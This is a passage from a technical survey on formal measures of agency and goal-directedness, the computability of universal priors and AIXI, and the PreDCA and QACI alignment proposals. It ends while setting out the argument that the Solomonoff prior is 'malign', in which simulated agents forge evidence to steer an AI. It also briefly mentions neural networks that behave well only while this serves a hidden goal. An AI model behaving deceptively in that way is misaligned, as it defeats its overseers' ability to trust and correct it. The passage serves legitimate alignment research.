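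MEG scores also depend on the choice of variables, somewhat as complexity-based scores depend on the choice of reference machine. If the variables include a language model's own text, the model can appear perfectly directed at producing exactly that text. If they leave out what a system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. MEG doesn't solve the problem of reversed rewards either, because a policy that minimises a utility function scores as highly as one that maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

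Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that behavioural measures can't determine how specific a goal is. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. When these goals predict the same behaviour, MEG gives no reason to prefer one. A complexity penalty would favour the goal with the shortest description, but which goal that is depends on the language used to describe them. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure.

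Experiments can distinguish some systems that complexity measures can't. *Discovering Agents* (2022) treats agents as systems whose outputs are "moved by reasons", and uses causal experiments to find them. If we changed the rules of chess, a search program that received the new rules would change its moves, while a stored table of moves would give the same ones as before. MacDermott and colleagues object that this method can give different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on which variables someone has labelled as mechanisms.

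### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Most newer measures also don't use program length. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with the performance its abilities would allow. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. A model that measures blocks badly can therefore still score 1 at building towers if it builds them as well as its measuring allows. The tester has to choose the task, so the measure can't be used to discover an unknown goal.

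*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a system whose chance of success, for every goal with up to n successive parts, is within a set margin of the best possible. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) stresses that there are usually many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and doesn't try to separate agents from other systems.

Other recent work uses graded scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, in which the lowest level for purpose is purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal. *Agents and Devices*, by contrast, treats AlphaGo's network as a strong candidate for agency even though it is entirely reactive. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) rates self-direction from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, using only observable behaviour.

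*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) uses description length to measure how well a whole agentic system compresses data, rather than how simple a goal would explain the system's behaviour.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural tests with measurements inside a model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, to find its way to a goal square in various grids. Its moves were less accurate in grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

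When the model needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. With the door removed and the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The model might have had a secondary goal of collecting keys, or just a tendency to move towards objects that usually matter. Accuracy at the main task can't distinguish these explanations.

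Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Some of its wrong turns may therefore come from errors in the map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

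## What can be computed under each choice

A definition can give an agent's intelligence an exact value that no program can calculate, and programs can approximate only some of these values. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that a model of a perfect agent is useless as a guide to practical research unless an ordinary program can approximate it. Whether one can depends on the model's complexity measure and on seemingly minor details, such as whether environments may stop.

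### The ladder

Mathematicians sort uncomputable quantities into levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. From the bottom, the ladder looks like this:

- **Computable.** A program calculates the quantity to any precision one asks for, as with π.
- **Approximable from one side.** A program produces estimates that only rise towards the true value, or only fall, but nobody knows how close they are. An example is the number of programs of up to n bits that eventually halt. One can run them all and count those that have halted so far.
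- **Limit computable.** The estimates may go up and down before they settle. An example is whether K(x) is odd or even. The answer may flip whenever a search finds a shorter program for x, but it can flip only finitely often.
- **Higher levels.** No ordinary program's estimates always settle on the right answer. An example is whether a program halts on every possible input. Even with a halting oracle, one could check the inputs one by one and find any failure, but never finish confirming that there is none.

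If we call computable quantities level 1, level 2 contains the limit-computable quantities, which a halting oracle makes computable. Level 3 contains whatever one could compute with an oracle that decides whether programs using a halting oracle halt, and each stronger oracle adds a level.

### Where the ingredients stand

One can approximate K from above by running all programs in parallel and keeping the length of the shortest one found so far that prints x. One can approximate Solomonoff probability from below, because each program that prints x adds to the total. The same is true of the weight 2^−K, which rises as the estimate of K falls. For strings, then, counting one program or all of them gives the same level of computability.

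Predictions are harder to compute, because the estimate of the ratio M(x1)/M(x) can move in either direction. Suppose the current estimates of M(x1) and M(x) are 0.02 and 0.04, which gives a ratio of 0.5. If the estimate of M(x) rises to 0.08, the ratio falls to 0.25. If the estimate of M(x1) then rises to 0.06, the ratio rises to 0.75. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that these predictions are limit computable but cannot be approximated from above or below.

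M includes programs that stop printing after a few bits. Leaving them out, on the grounds that they don't describe an endless sequence, requires knowing which programs print forever. Leike and Hutter showed that on some reference machines the prior without them is not even limit computable.

For whole hypotheses, counting all programs does seem to raise the level. The usual weights can be approximated from below, but Lang's prior, w(ν), probably can't, because we have to know which descriptions are equivalent. With a halting oracle, we can confirm that two descriptions differ by finding a string to which they give different probabilities, but we can't confirm that they never differ. So we can start with the total weight of all descriptions and subtract the weight of each one that turns out not to describe ν. This procedure approaches w(ν) from above but needs the oracle, which puts Lang's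 prior at level 3 or lower.

Kt and the speed priors are computable, though slowly, because slow programs count for little and a calculation knows when it can stop.

### The level of Legg–Hutter intelligence

The level of Legg–Hutter intelligence for a computable policy π depends on which environments we admit.

Suppose first that environments may stop producing observations, as a program does when it enters an endless loop. The score is then approximable from below:

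1. A program can list all environments whose probabilities are approximable from below. If an environment would ever pay more than 1 in total, the program replaces it with a version that stops just before that point.
2. The expected reward of π in an environment is a sum over finite histories, in which each history contributes its probability times its latest reward. Rewards are never negative, so the estimate of this sum can only rise.
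3. The estimate of 2^−K can only rise too, and so can the total over all entries in the list.

If rewards could be negative, the score would be the difference between two rising sums, and so only limit computable in general.

Read strictly, Legg and Hutter's definition admits only environments with proper probabilities, which never stop. With a halting oracle, one can calculate the score over the larger class that includes environments that stop, then subtract the contribution of each environment found to stop. The strict score can therefore be approximated from above with the oracle.

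A policy's score may not be limit computable, meaning that no ordinary program can produce estimates that converge to it. For each number n, we can give the reference machine a short program for an environment that rewards only policies whose first moves spell out n. After those moves, the environment tests program number n on one input after another and produces its next observation only when the current test halts, so it runs forever only if program n halts on every input. If the weights come from counting programs, we can design the rest of the machine so that we could determine from these policies' scores which programs halt on every input. The score is then not limit computable.

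Counting running time as part of complexity makes the score computable if the test lasts a fixed number of cycles. Under a weight based on Kt^max, the programs that are too long or too slow to run can add only a small amount to the score, and we can calculate an upper bound on that amount in advance. Excluding environments that stop makes the score less computable, counting running time makes it more computable, and the choice between K and Solomonoff probability makes no difference to its computability.

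### AIXI and its near-optimal versions

Finding the best policy is harder than scoring a given one. Leike and Hutter first show that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. Consider an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and gives full reward forever once the agent does anything else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would also be computable, so AIXI would give it some positive weight w. After following its own policy for long enough, AIXI would expect almost no further reward. But it would expect at least w from doing something else, so it would do that instead, which contradicts the assumption that it was following its own policy.

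Two features of AIXI raise its level of incomputability. The first is that actions can tie. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, either will do, but no finite number of estimates can confirm that they are equal. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best.

The other is the original formula for expected reward over an unlimited future, which counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original formula favours the second action because it ignores the reward of 1. Leike and Hutter replace it with a formula that counts every reward received, which sensibly favours the first action and also lowers the level.

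| | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula, unlimited future | level 4 | level 3 |
| Original formula, fixed lifetime | level 3 | level 2 |
| Revised formula | level 3 | level 2 |
| Known computable environment | level 2 | level 1 |

These are upper bounds. On some machines, no near-optimal agent is limit computable under the original formula with an unlimited future, but under the revised formula one always exists. Its margin ε can shrink over time, so accepting a margin loses little.

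Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by following a stored table of AIXI's actions, but no algorithm can compute such tables for every length.

AIXI may also explore too little to correct its initial biases. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit-computable agent that explores more and whose performance, averaged over time, approaches the best possible.

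An agent that plans with a computable prior, such as a speed prior, can treat that prior as a known environment. A near-optimal policy is then computable if the agent's lifetime is fixed, or if the total weight on rewards after a given time shrinks toward zero at a known rate as that time increases.

### Bounds on Kosoy's g

Kosoy asked how much computation it takes to evaluate g, either from a program for the policy or just by querying the policy, and left the question open. The bounds below follow from her definitions but are not hers.

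In the K version, no program can confirm in general that a policy has a high g. If one could, we could search through finite lists of moves until it confirmed that some list has a g above n. The hiding game guarantees that such lists exist for every n. The search consists of a fixed routine plus the number n, so it describes the list it finds in at most about 2 log n bits plus a constant. But g can't exceed the policy's own complexity by more than a constant, so for large n the list's g would be far below n, which contradicts the confirmation that it is above n.

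It follows that g is not approximable from below. A 1,000-bit procedure can never certify a g much above 1,000 bits, however long it runs. The length of any program for the policy gives an upper bound on g, up to a constant. We can therefore prove that a policy has little goal-directed intelligence, but not that it has a very large amount. The same argument applies to the program-counting variant g′, because it also can't exceed the policy's complexity by more than a constant and it grows without limit as computable policies approach AIXI in the guessing game.

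Next, an upper bound on the level. If the policy's program has ℓ bits, only finitely many candidates matter:

1. A goal that gives every history the same utility guarantees that g is at least −c, for some fixed c. A goal and machine that need many more than ℓ bits together can't do better than this.
2. Policies that need more than ℓ bits can't be the simplest that do as well, because the policy itself needs only ℓ.
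3. For each remaining combination, we have to know whether the goal's program works on every history, whether the machine is universal, and whether the rival policy does at least as well as the original.

The oracle that defines level 4 can answer each of these questions, so g is at level 4 or lower.

The time version is computable if goals, beliefs and policies are all finite automata, the penalty on beliefs is their own complexity, and the complexity measure counts every resource, including the time needed to build each automaton. Only finitely many candidates then have complexity below any given bound, and each takes a limited time to build. Solving linear equations gives their expected utilities, so an exhaustive search can compute g. If the measure did not count building time, the halting problem would return.

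Searching for a list with a high g no longer leads to a contradiction, because the search takes so long that the program performing it has high complexity under a measure that counts running time.

The table collects the levels. "Level 3 at most" means that an exact answer may require an oracle.

| Quantity | Level |
|---|---|
| Kt and the speed priors | computable, but slow |
| K | approximable from above |
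| Solomonoff probability and the weight 2^−K | approximable from below |
| Solomonoff predictions | limit computable |
| Solomonoff probability without programs that stop | level 3 at most |
| Lang's prior over hypotheses | level 3 at most |
| Legg–Hutter intelligence, environments may stop | approximable from below |
| Legg–Hutter intelligence, environments never stop | level 3 at most |
| Legg–Hutter intelligence, time charged, fixed number of cycles | computable |
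| AIXI within ε of optimal, revised formula | limit computable |
| Kosoy's g, K version | level 4 at most; not approximable from below |
| Kosoy's g, finite automata with every resource charged | computable |

The test in *Agents and Devices* compares two sums over programs. Even if both sums can be approximated from below, the estimated probability that a system is an agent can rise and fall as more programs finish, much as Solomonoff's predictions do.

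### The price of a computable prior

No computable prior can predict every computable sequence, by the same argument that ruled out a fast approximation of the speed priors. Given any computable predictor, a program can always print the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor is wrong at every step.

The same argument shows why M is not computable. If it were, a program could always print the next bit to which M assigns the lower probability. Suppose that program is 500 bits long. M would then give every beginning of its output a probability of at least 2^−500. But each new bit would at least halve the probability, so after 501 bits it would be at most 2^−501.

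Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) conclude in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that no computable learning algorithm can learn all computable data. The result doesn't depend on how the algorithm represents its hypotheses or on whether it uses hypotheses at all.

Speed priors don't guarantee good predictions for sequences that are slow to compute. The bound on S_Kt's errors grows with the logarithm of the time needed to print the sequence. It still holds for the sequence built to defeat S_Kt, but may be uninformative there. If calculating the predictions takes doubly exponential time, printing that sequence may too, and the bound then exceeds the number of bits. No polynomial-time program can compute S_Kt, so it lies outside the class of fast predictors, just as a predictor for all computable sequences would have to be uncomputable.

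An agent that uses M acts on its predictions, which are only limit computable, even though M itself is approximable from below. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that M dominates every semimeasure that is approximable from below, including itself. This is possible because a semimeasure may leave some probability unassigned.

### Machines that may revise their output

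In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber gives programs more freedom instead of restricting them. He considers general machines, which, unlike monotone ones, may rewrite their output. A program describes an object on such a machine if every bit of its output eventually stops changing. He also defines an intermediate type, the enumerable output machine, which may revise its output only to a string that comes later in alphabetical order.

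Letting a machine revise its output can make descriptions much shorter. An enumerable output machine can approximate Chaitin's constant, the halting probability, from below by printing its current estimate and correcting it upwards. A program for the first n bits therefore needs to contain little more than the number n. For a million bits, that is a few dozen bits plus a constant, whereas a monotone machine needs about a million. Some other strings need about n bits on an enumerable output machine but only about log n bits on a general machine.

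These complexities can be harder to determine than K. Complexity is limit computable on enumerable output machines but not on general machines. No procedure can tell, even in the limit, whether a program's output on a general machine will settle. The paper also includes a proof by Hutter that no limit-computable probability distribution dominates all the others, so extending the class of distributions to this level doesn't produce a universal prior for the whole class.

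Schmidhuber's coding theorem for enumerable output machines included a small logarithmic correction. Poland (2004), in *A coding theorem for Enumerable Output Machines*, proved a version without it, using a different definition of complexity that he considered more natural. Under this definition, counting all programs and using the shortest one again give nearly the same answer. Enumerable output machines can describe infinite sequences as well as finite strings, and the resulting distributions are true probabilities rather than semimeasures.

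### Agents that must predict their equals

AIXI's hypotheses can all be approximated from below, but its own choices cannot. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses. Simulation doesn't help, because each agent would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. An agent with a speed prior has a similar problem, because its calculations take longer than those of the environments its guarantee covers.

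Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. The task is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which members of the class they face. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves it with a reflective oracle. A program can query this oracle to find out whether any program, including itself, outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle's answer is reliable unless the probability equals p, in which case it may be random.

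Letting the oracle answer randomly prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. An oracle that always answered "yes" or always answered "no" would be wrong. If it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

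If a program might run forever without producing an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs. Every program then defines a proper strategy, so one can list all the strategies without finding out which programs halt. The class contains all computable strategies and optimal strategies for any prior over the class that can be approximated from below. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so the construction stays at level 2.

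Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who update their beliefs in this class learn to predict each other in a known repeated game. Their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players who care almost only about the next round end up choosing nearly at random.

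If the players don't know the game, they need to explore more. They can pick an environment at random according to their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were the real one, and repeat. This method also leads to an approximate equilibrium.

Earlier theorems seemed to rule such results out. One of them, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class always chooses an action that the random one takes with at least a certain probability. A diagonal argument shows that the new class violates this assumption. The class contains a strategy that does the opposite of the t-th program at step t, and no deterministic strategy in the class meets Nachbar's condition for it, so his theorem does not apply.

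Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, object that a reflective oracle distributes the missing probability arbitrarily, so part of the agent's prior has nothing to do with complexity. They prove that there is an alternative oracle that answers queries about a mixture of all programs that use it, each weighted by 2^−K. Programs that never produce an output add nothing to this mixture, as in Solomonoff's original prior. But with this oracle, all agents must have the same prior. Each agent can also make only a limited number of queries per action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

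In this framework, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own actions. Describing two agents that share a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. The prior therefore favours universes with similar agents, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what the others will do. Meulemans and colleagues show that this can lead identical agents to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory. A prior that also penalised running time would still favour similar agents, because two copies take about as long to run as two unrelated agents of equal speed.

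## Alignment proposals that must identify the user and the user's goals

A hypothesis about a whole universe describes the AI, its user and everything else, but it doesn't specify which part is the user. Two alignment proposals try to find that part mathematically and to work out what the user wants from the same description. In Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, the AI searches the universe for agents and selects one of them as its user. In Tamsin Leake's QACI, it searches for a particular computer file and estimates how the file's owner would have replied to a different file. Both proposals use a complexity measure to identify the user, so a different measure could give the AI a different goal.

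### Locating an agent without extra bits

PreDCA builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, the framework behind the probability version of Kosoy's g. As Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), infra-Bayesianism deals with agents that can't assume their true environment is among their hypotheses. Such an agent holds a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

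The physicalist part changes what the hypotheses describe. AIXI's hypotheses predict the agent's own observations. To predict a camera's output, a program needs the laws of physics plus rules for finding the camera in the universe and reading its pixels. Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel think these rules probably take more bits than the laws. Counting all programs would reduce the extra bits, since many different rules pick out the same camera, but would not eliminate them.

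Strange exceptions also add little complexity to hypotheses about observations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of a belief that a constant of physics will double as soon as every pixel of the camera has the same colour. Stating this exception takes far fewer bits in terms of pixels than in terms of particles.

A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside, including which computations it runs. The universe runs a program if the physical world would be different if the program had given a different output. When someone types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the display depends on the answer, so the universe runs that computation. An agent can find itself by checking where the universe runs its own source code, so the hypothesis needs no extra bits to locate the agent. The agent's goal also refers to computations, so the agent can care about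 people it never observes.

### PreDCA step by step

PreDCA stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. Kosoy later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, the name used in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The AI would proceed as follows:

1. Work out which programs the universe runs, and measure how agent-like each one is. A program's score is the highest value of g − K(U) over all goals U.
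2. Look for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently.
3. Select the user from among them. The person who switches the AI on is a precursor, but so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. Possible criteria include how quickly the precursor's actions can affect the AI, and whether it fits a rough model of a human from cognitive science.
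4. Infer the user's goal from what the user did before the AI existed. The AI then can't make its task easier by changing what the user wants.
5. Choose the policy that best serves this goal, or a combination of goals if there are several users.

In the fourth step, Kosoy gives each candidate goal U the probability

Pr(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr [ a random policy does at least as well as the user's policy, judged by U ]

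The random policy is drawn from a distribution ξ. Since g is minus the logarithm of the probability in the denominator, the weight of U is 2^(g − K(U)). If a goal takes one more bit to describe, a random policy must be half as likely to match the user's policy for the goal to have the same weight.

The same score helps the AI identify the user's program. Infinitely many programs could have produced the actions the AI knows about, and the AI picks the most agent-like of them.

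### Health or taste

Suppose a user chose between two lunches on each of 100 days. The user picked the healthier lunch on 90 days and the tastier one on 88, and the healthier lunch was often also the tastier one. The AI considers two goals, health and taste, which count the days with the healthier lunch and the days with the tastier lunch. A random policy that tosses a coin every day does at least as well as the user on health with probability 2^−55.9 and on taste with probability 2^−49.9, so g is 55.9 bits for health and 49.9 for taste.

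Suppose the health goal has sixteen 40-bit programs, each of which takes 2^30 steps to forecast a meal's effects over many years, and the taste goal has a single 32-bit program that takes 2^10 steps. The table shows each goal's g minus its complexity.

| Measure applied to goals | Health | Taste | More probable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity, K | 15.9 bits | 17.9 bits | taste, by about 4 to 1 |
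| Probability-based complexity | 19.9 bits | 17.9 bits | health, by about 4 to 1 |
| Levin complexity, Kt | −14.1 bits | 7.9 bits | taste, by about 4 million to 1 |
| Speed prior, S_Kt | −10.1 bits | 7.9 bits | taste, by about 270,000 to 1 |

Counting all programs reverses the result under K, because there are more ways to compute health. Penalizing computation time strongly favours taste, because its consequences are immediate. This bias is worrying for an alignment proposal, since many things people care about take a long time to compute, while poor substitutes for them may be quick to check.

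The measure also affects whether the user counts as an agent. With a threshold of 10 bits, the user qualifies under K and probability-based complexity, but not under either of the measures that penalize running time.

### Which random policies to compare with

The distribution ξ also needs a complexity measure. Coin tosses work poorly in the long run because they favour the contrived goal of behaving exactly as this user's brain would. Each choice the user makes between two options adds one bit to that goal's g without lengthening its description. Once the user has made more choices than there are bits in a description of the brain, its g exceeds its description length, and the goal eventually scores higher than any goal the user pursues imperfectly.

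The simplicity prior that Kosoy suggests for ξ prevents this. A random program could describe the brain by chance, so g for the contrived goal is at most the length of that description plus a constant. Subtracting the goal's complexity leaves roughly zero.

However, a simplicity prior also removes most of the difference between the scores for health and taste, because a short routine can turn either goal into a policy, as in the K version of g. If the routine "always pick the lunch that scores higher" takes 10 bits, both goals score at most 10 bits after subtracting K, no matter how many days of data the AI has.

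Penalizing ξ for running time raises the scores of goals that require long planning. But the penalty must then apply to goals too. Otherwise the contrived goal could gain the logarithm of the brain's running time, which is 80 bits if simulating the brain takes 2^80 steps. With both penalties, health again scores at most about 10 bits, because choosing a healthy lunch takes little more computation than judging whether a lunch is healthy.

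Under K or Solomonoff probability, the weight of a goal is at best limit computable, because it is a ratio of two quantities approximated from below, as Solomonoff's predictions are. The weight is computable if every measure penalizes running time, there are finitely many possible worlds, and a program can compare utilities exactly. Counting all programs for a goal causes no special difficulty, because the AI can weight each program separately without checking which ones define the same goal. Estimating g by sampling is still slow, because it would take about 2^56 coin-tossing policies to find one that matches the user on health.

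### Weak optimisers and unintended agents

People often make mistakes in pursuing their own goals. Supporters of PreDCA hope that its penalty on complex goals will separate these mistakes from what users want, because a goal that accounted for every mistake would take too long to describe.

The lunch example, with coin tosses for ξ, shows when this works. Consider the goal "the healthier lunch, except on these ten days", the ten days being those when the user chose the other lunch. The user's policy fits this goal perfectly, so g rises from 55.9 to 100 bits, a gain of 44.1. Listing ten arbitrary days out of 100 takes about 44.0 bits, plus a few more to explain how to use the list. The plain health goal therefore scores higher by only those few bits.

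If the lapses came on every tenth day, describing the exception might take only 15 bits, and the new goal would score about 29 bits better. The AI would then give the user an unhealthy lunch every tenth day. Whether that is right depends on whether the user enjoys an occasional treat or regrets it every time. Changing the complexity measure hardly helps, because the exception is quick to compute and can be added to any program that specifies the health goal. This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating preferences from planning errors.

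PreDCA might also select the wrong agent. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* mentions a nearby fly and evolution as possibilities. If ξ depends only on length, a program's length limits its g, so evolution would score low if a short program describes it, however much computation it has performed. Including running time in ξ raises this limit by the logarithm of evolution's running time and makes evolution a stronger candidate. If the AI instead compared each program only with the simplest policy that does as well, it might select a source of random noise, like the lists of random moves in the hiding game. PreDCA must therefore rely heavily on its criteria for selecting the user. A hostile hypothesis in the AI's prior could also lead the AI to select a false user.

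Relying on the user's past is also a weakness because someone could destroy or forge the evidence. Defenders of the proposal reply that events leave many physical traces, which a capable AI could use to reconstruct what happened. This is plausible for ordinary forgeries, but it doesn't establish a limit on how much information can be lost.

### Goals that could never prefer less

In the original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent's goal had to satisfy a monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make a universe worse. So destroying everything is always the worst outcome, and creating another world can't be bad, even if that world contains nothing but suffering. Most people disagree, and if the user does too, their real goal would not be among the candidates PreDCA considers, and no way of weighting those candidates could fix that.

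Kosoy and Appel called this odd. They suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists or that the formalism may need repair, and they also considered accepting the principle.

The monotonicity principle came from how the framework translated physics into computations. The translation could establish that the universe runs a given program, but never that it doesn't, so every hypothesis allowed for additional computations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a new translation that starts from the possibilities with the fewest computations consistent with the physics. Hypotheses can now rule computations out, and goals no longer have to be monotonic. One drawback is that narrowing one's beliefs about physics and mathematics can add possibilities about which computations run.

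Kosoy has also described a variant in which the AI treats the user, but not itself, as a privileged observer. The user's goal can then depend on the user's own actions and observations, without any monotonicity requirement. This variant brings back the added complexity of locating someone in the universe, so the AI might come to believe that the user lives in a simulation. Kosoy argues that the user would find the same hypothesis persuasive, so the AI would still share the user's beliefs. Even if that is right, a shared false belief could lead the AI to do something the user would regret.

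By 2025 the monotonicity problem had a proposed solution, but PreDCA was still far from a working method. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has yet defined a form of regret that physicalist agents can provably reduce by learning, and without one there is no proof that such an agent would be safe. Recent work by Kosoy and collaborators includes regret bounds for agents that hold sets of probability distributions, which may help. Kosoy has since renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism to Formal Computational Realism, and PreDCA to Computational Superimitation.

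### QACI and the search for a file

In QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), the user stores a large random file, the "question", on a computer before launching the AI. The user has perhaps a week to store an answer. The AI's formal goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. This hypothetical answer is a mathematical formula for scoring actions, and the AI outputs the action it expects to score highest.

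A week is a short time to decide what an AI should do, so the user may use their answer to request further intervals. One hypothetical version of the user can pass notes to the next, or set up many intervals in parallel in case one fails.

Leake took from PreDCA the idea of relying on the user as they were before the AI existed. But she prefers to search for a string of bits rather than an agent, because deciding what counts as an agent requires a theory of agency, and a random file of several gigabytes is very unlikely to turn up anywhere else by chance.

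*Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (Leake and Persson, 2023) defines the search for a file in the world using pairs of programs. One program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else. The other rebuilds the world with any file of the same length in its place. A pair gets more weight if it is simple and fast and the rebuilt world shares much of its past with the original. The total weight of all successful pairs measures how strongly a world contains the file, so the method needs a distribution over programs and can't use only the shortest one.

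The AI also receives data such as its own code and a copy of Wikipedia. A hypothesis counts only if the search finds this data in the same universe, some of it from before the question and some from after.

### Where QACI charges for time

Leake and Persson call their measure "kolmogorov simplicity", but it isn't based on K. They suggest defining it in a similar way to the measure Soares recommended, by adding up programs:

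weight of x ∝ the sum of 1 / (2^ℓ(p) × (n + 1))² over all programs p and step counts n for which x is on the tape after n steps

The squares keep the total finite even though the programs don't have to be self-delimiting. If a program halts after t steps and leaves x on the tape, x stays there, so every later step adds another term. These terms sum to about 2^−2ℓ(p) / t, so the measure behaves much like S_Fast, Schmidhuber's original speed prior.

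One reason to add up programs for a whole pair is that information shared by the two programs counts only once. For example, both may need instructions for reading a laptop's memory from the positions of its particles. Different searches can also share this kind of information.

Leake and Persson's sketch weights whole universes in a similar way. Each bit of the initial state adds two bits to a universe's penalty, and so does each doubling of the number of steps, which amounts to dividing the weight by the square of that number. Leake rejects a weight that halves at every step, because worlds that take long to compute would then have almost no weight. She admits that the square is one natural choice among several. The earlier universe of 1,000 bits and 2^400 steps has a penalty of 2,800 bits, while its rival that computes only what the observer sees, with 1,200 bits and 2^100 steps, has a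 penalty of 2,600. QACI would therefore give the rival 2^200 times the weight of the whole universe, whereas S_Fast gave the whole universe 2^100 times the weight of the rival. Leake and Persson also use a quantum computer as the reference machine for universes, since a universe like ours might take exponentially longer to simulate on an ordinary one.

Replacing this measure with K or Solomonoff probability would also undermine the proposal's protection against forged answers. Each answer carries a signature of 2^31 bits, which a very slow function computes from the answer and the question. Without signatures, the search might find answers that nobody wrote, because the splitting program could add a chosen text to whatever it reads from an empty stretch of memory, and the empty memory would then count as containing that text. To forge a signed answer this way, the program has to compute the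 signature itself. K and Solomonoff probability ignore computation time, so under either one the program would only need to be longer by the length of the slow function's code, which is likely to be short.

Penalizing running time deters such forgeries only if computing the signature takes longer than the rest of the search. The two programs must already read and rebuild an entire world, which takes more steps than any ordinary computer could perform, so a signature that an ordinary computer can produce would add almost nothing to their running time. Leake and Persson suggest using a function that requires a quantum computer. The user could then compute the signature quickly, but the two programs might need exponentially longer if they run on an ordinary machine.

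### Objections to an uncomputable goal

A program can calculate the simplicity measure to any precision, because very long programs and very large step counts contribute little. QACI's full formula is still uncomputable, because it admits only programs that halt on every input, which no algorithm can check in general, and because the user's answer may contain any mathematical expression. Changing the complexity measure wouldn't remove either obstacle.

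*The formal goal is a pointer* replies to this objection that the formula only has to point to the user's values. The AI can make informed guesses about the result, as people can guess what a friend is thinking without simulating the history of the universe. The proposal therefore depends on how good the guesses are. A commenter on Leake's dialogue objected that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked at all, so no one could safely start with a weaker system.

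The search can also find the wrong file. Leake hopes that accidental matches will behave like noise and cancel out when the AI averages over them. Deliberate forgeries by other intelligent agents are harder to handle, and she suggests a bargaining rule that limits what such agents can gain through threats. If someone launches a dangerous AI during one of the hypothetical weeks, the answer also might not come from the user.

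QACI has received less public work recently than Kosoy's framework. The 2023 formula left important parts unresolved, including the slow signature function and the rule for combining different scores. It also assumes an AI that reliably pursues whatever formal goal it receives. Leake treats building such an AI as a separate problem.

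## Choosing a prior to keep out deceptive or manipulative hypotheses

PreDCA and QACI both have to guard against hypotheses in which other agents forge the AI's evidence. This worry goes back to 2016, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior is "malign" because some of its short programs contain intelligent beings with reasons to manipulate whoever relies on the prior. A similar worry applies to trained neural networks, which might behave well only as long as doing so serves some other goal. Researchers have suggested penalizing computation as a remedy in both cases.

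### How a short program could manipulate its user

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out Christiano's argument along with the main objections. It has six premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate a universe in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of the inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, which gives their universe weight in the Solomonoff prior. They also care about what happens in other universes.
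3. They can control the part of their universe that the program reads out as its output.
4. They can work out who uses the prior for important decisions, and can reproduce what such a user has observed so far.
5. Their program is about as short as the honest program for the same observations, or shorter.
6. At a critical moment, they change the output to steer the user's decision.

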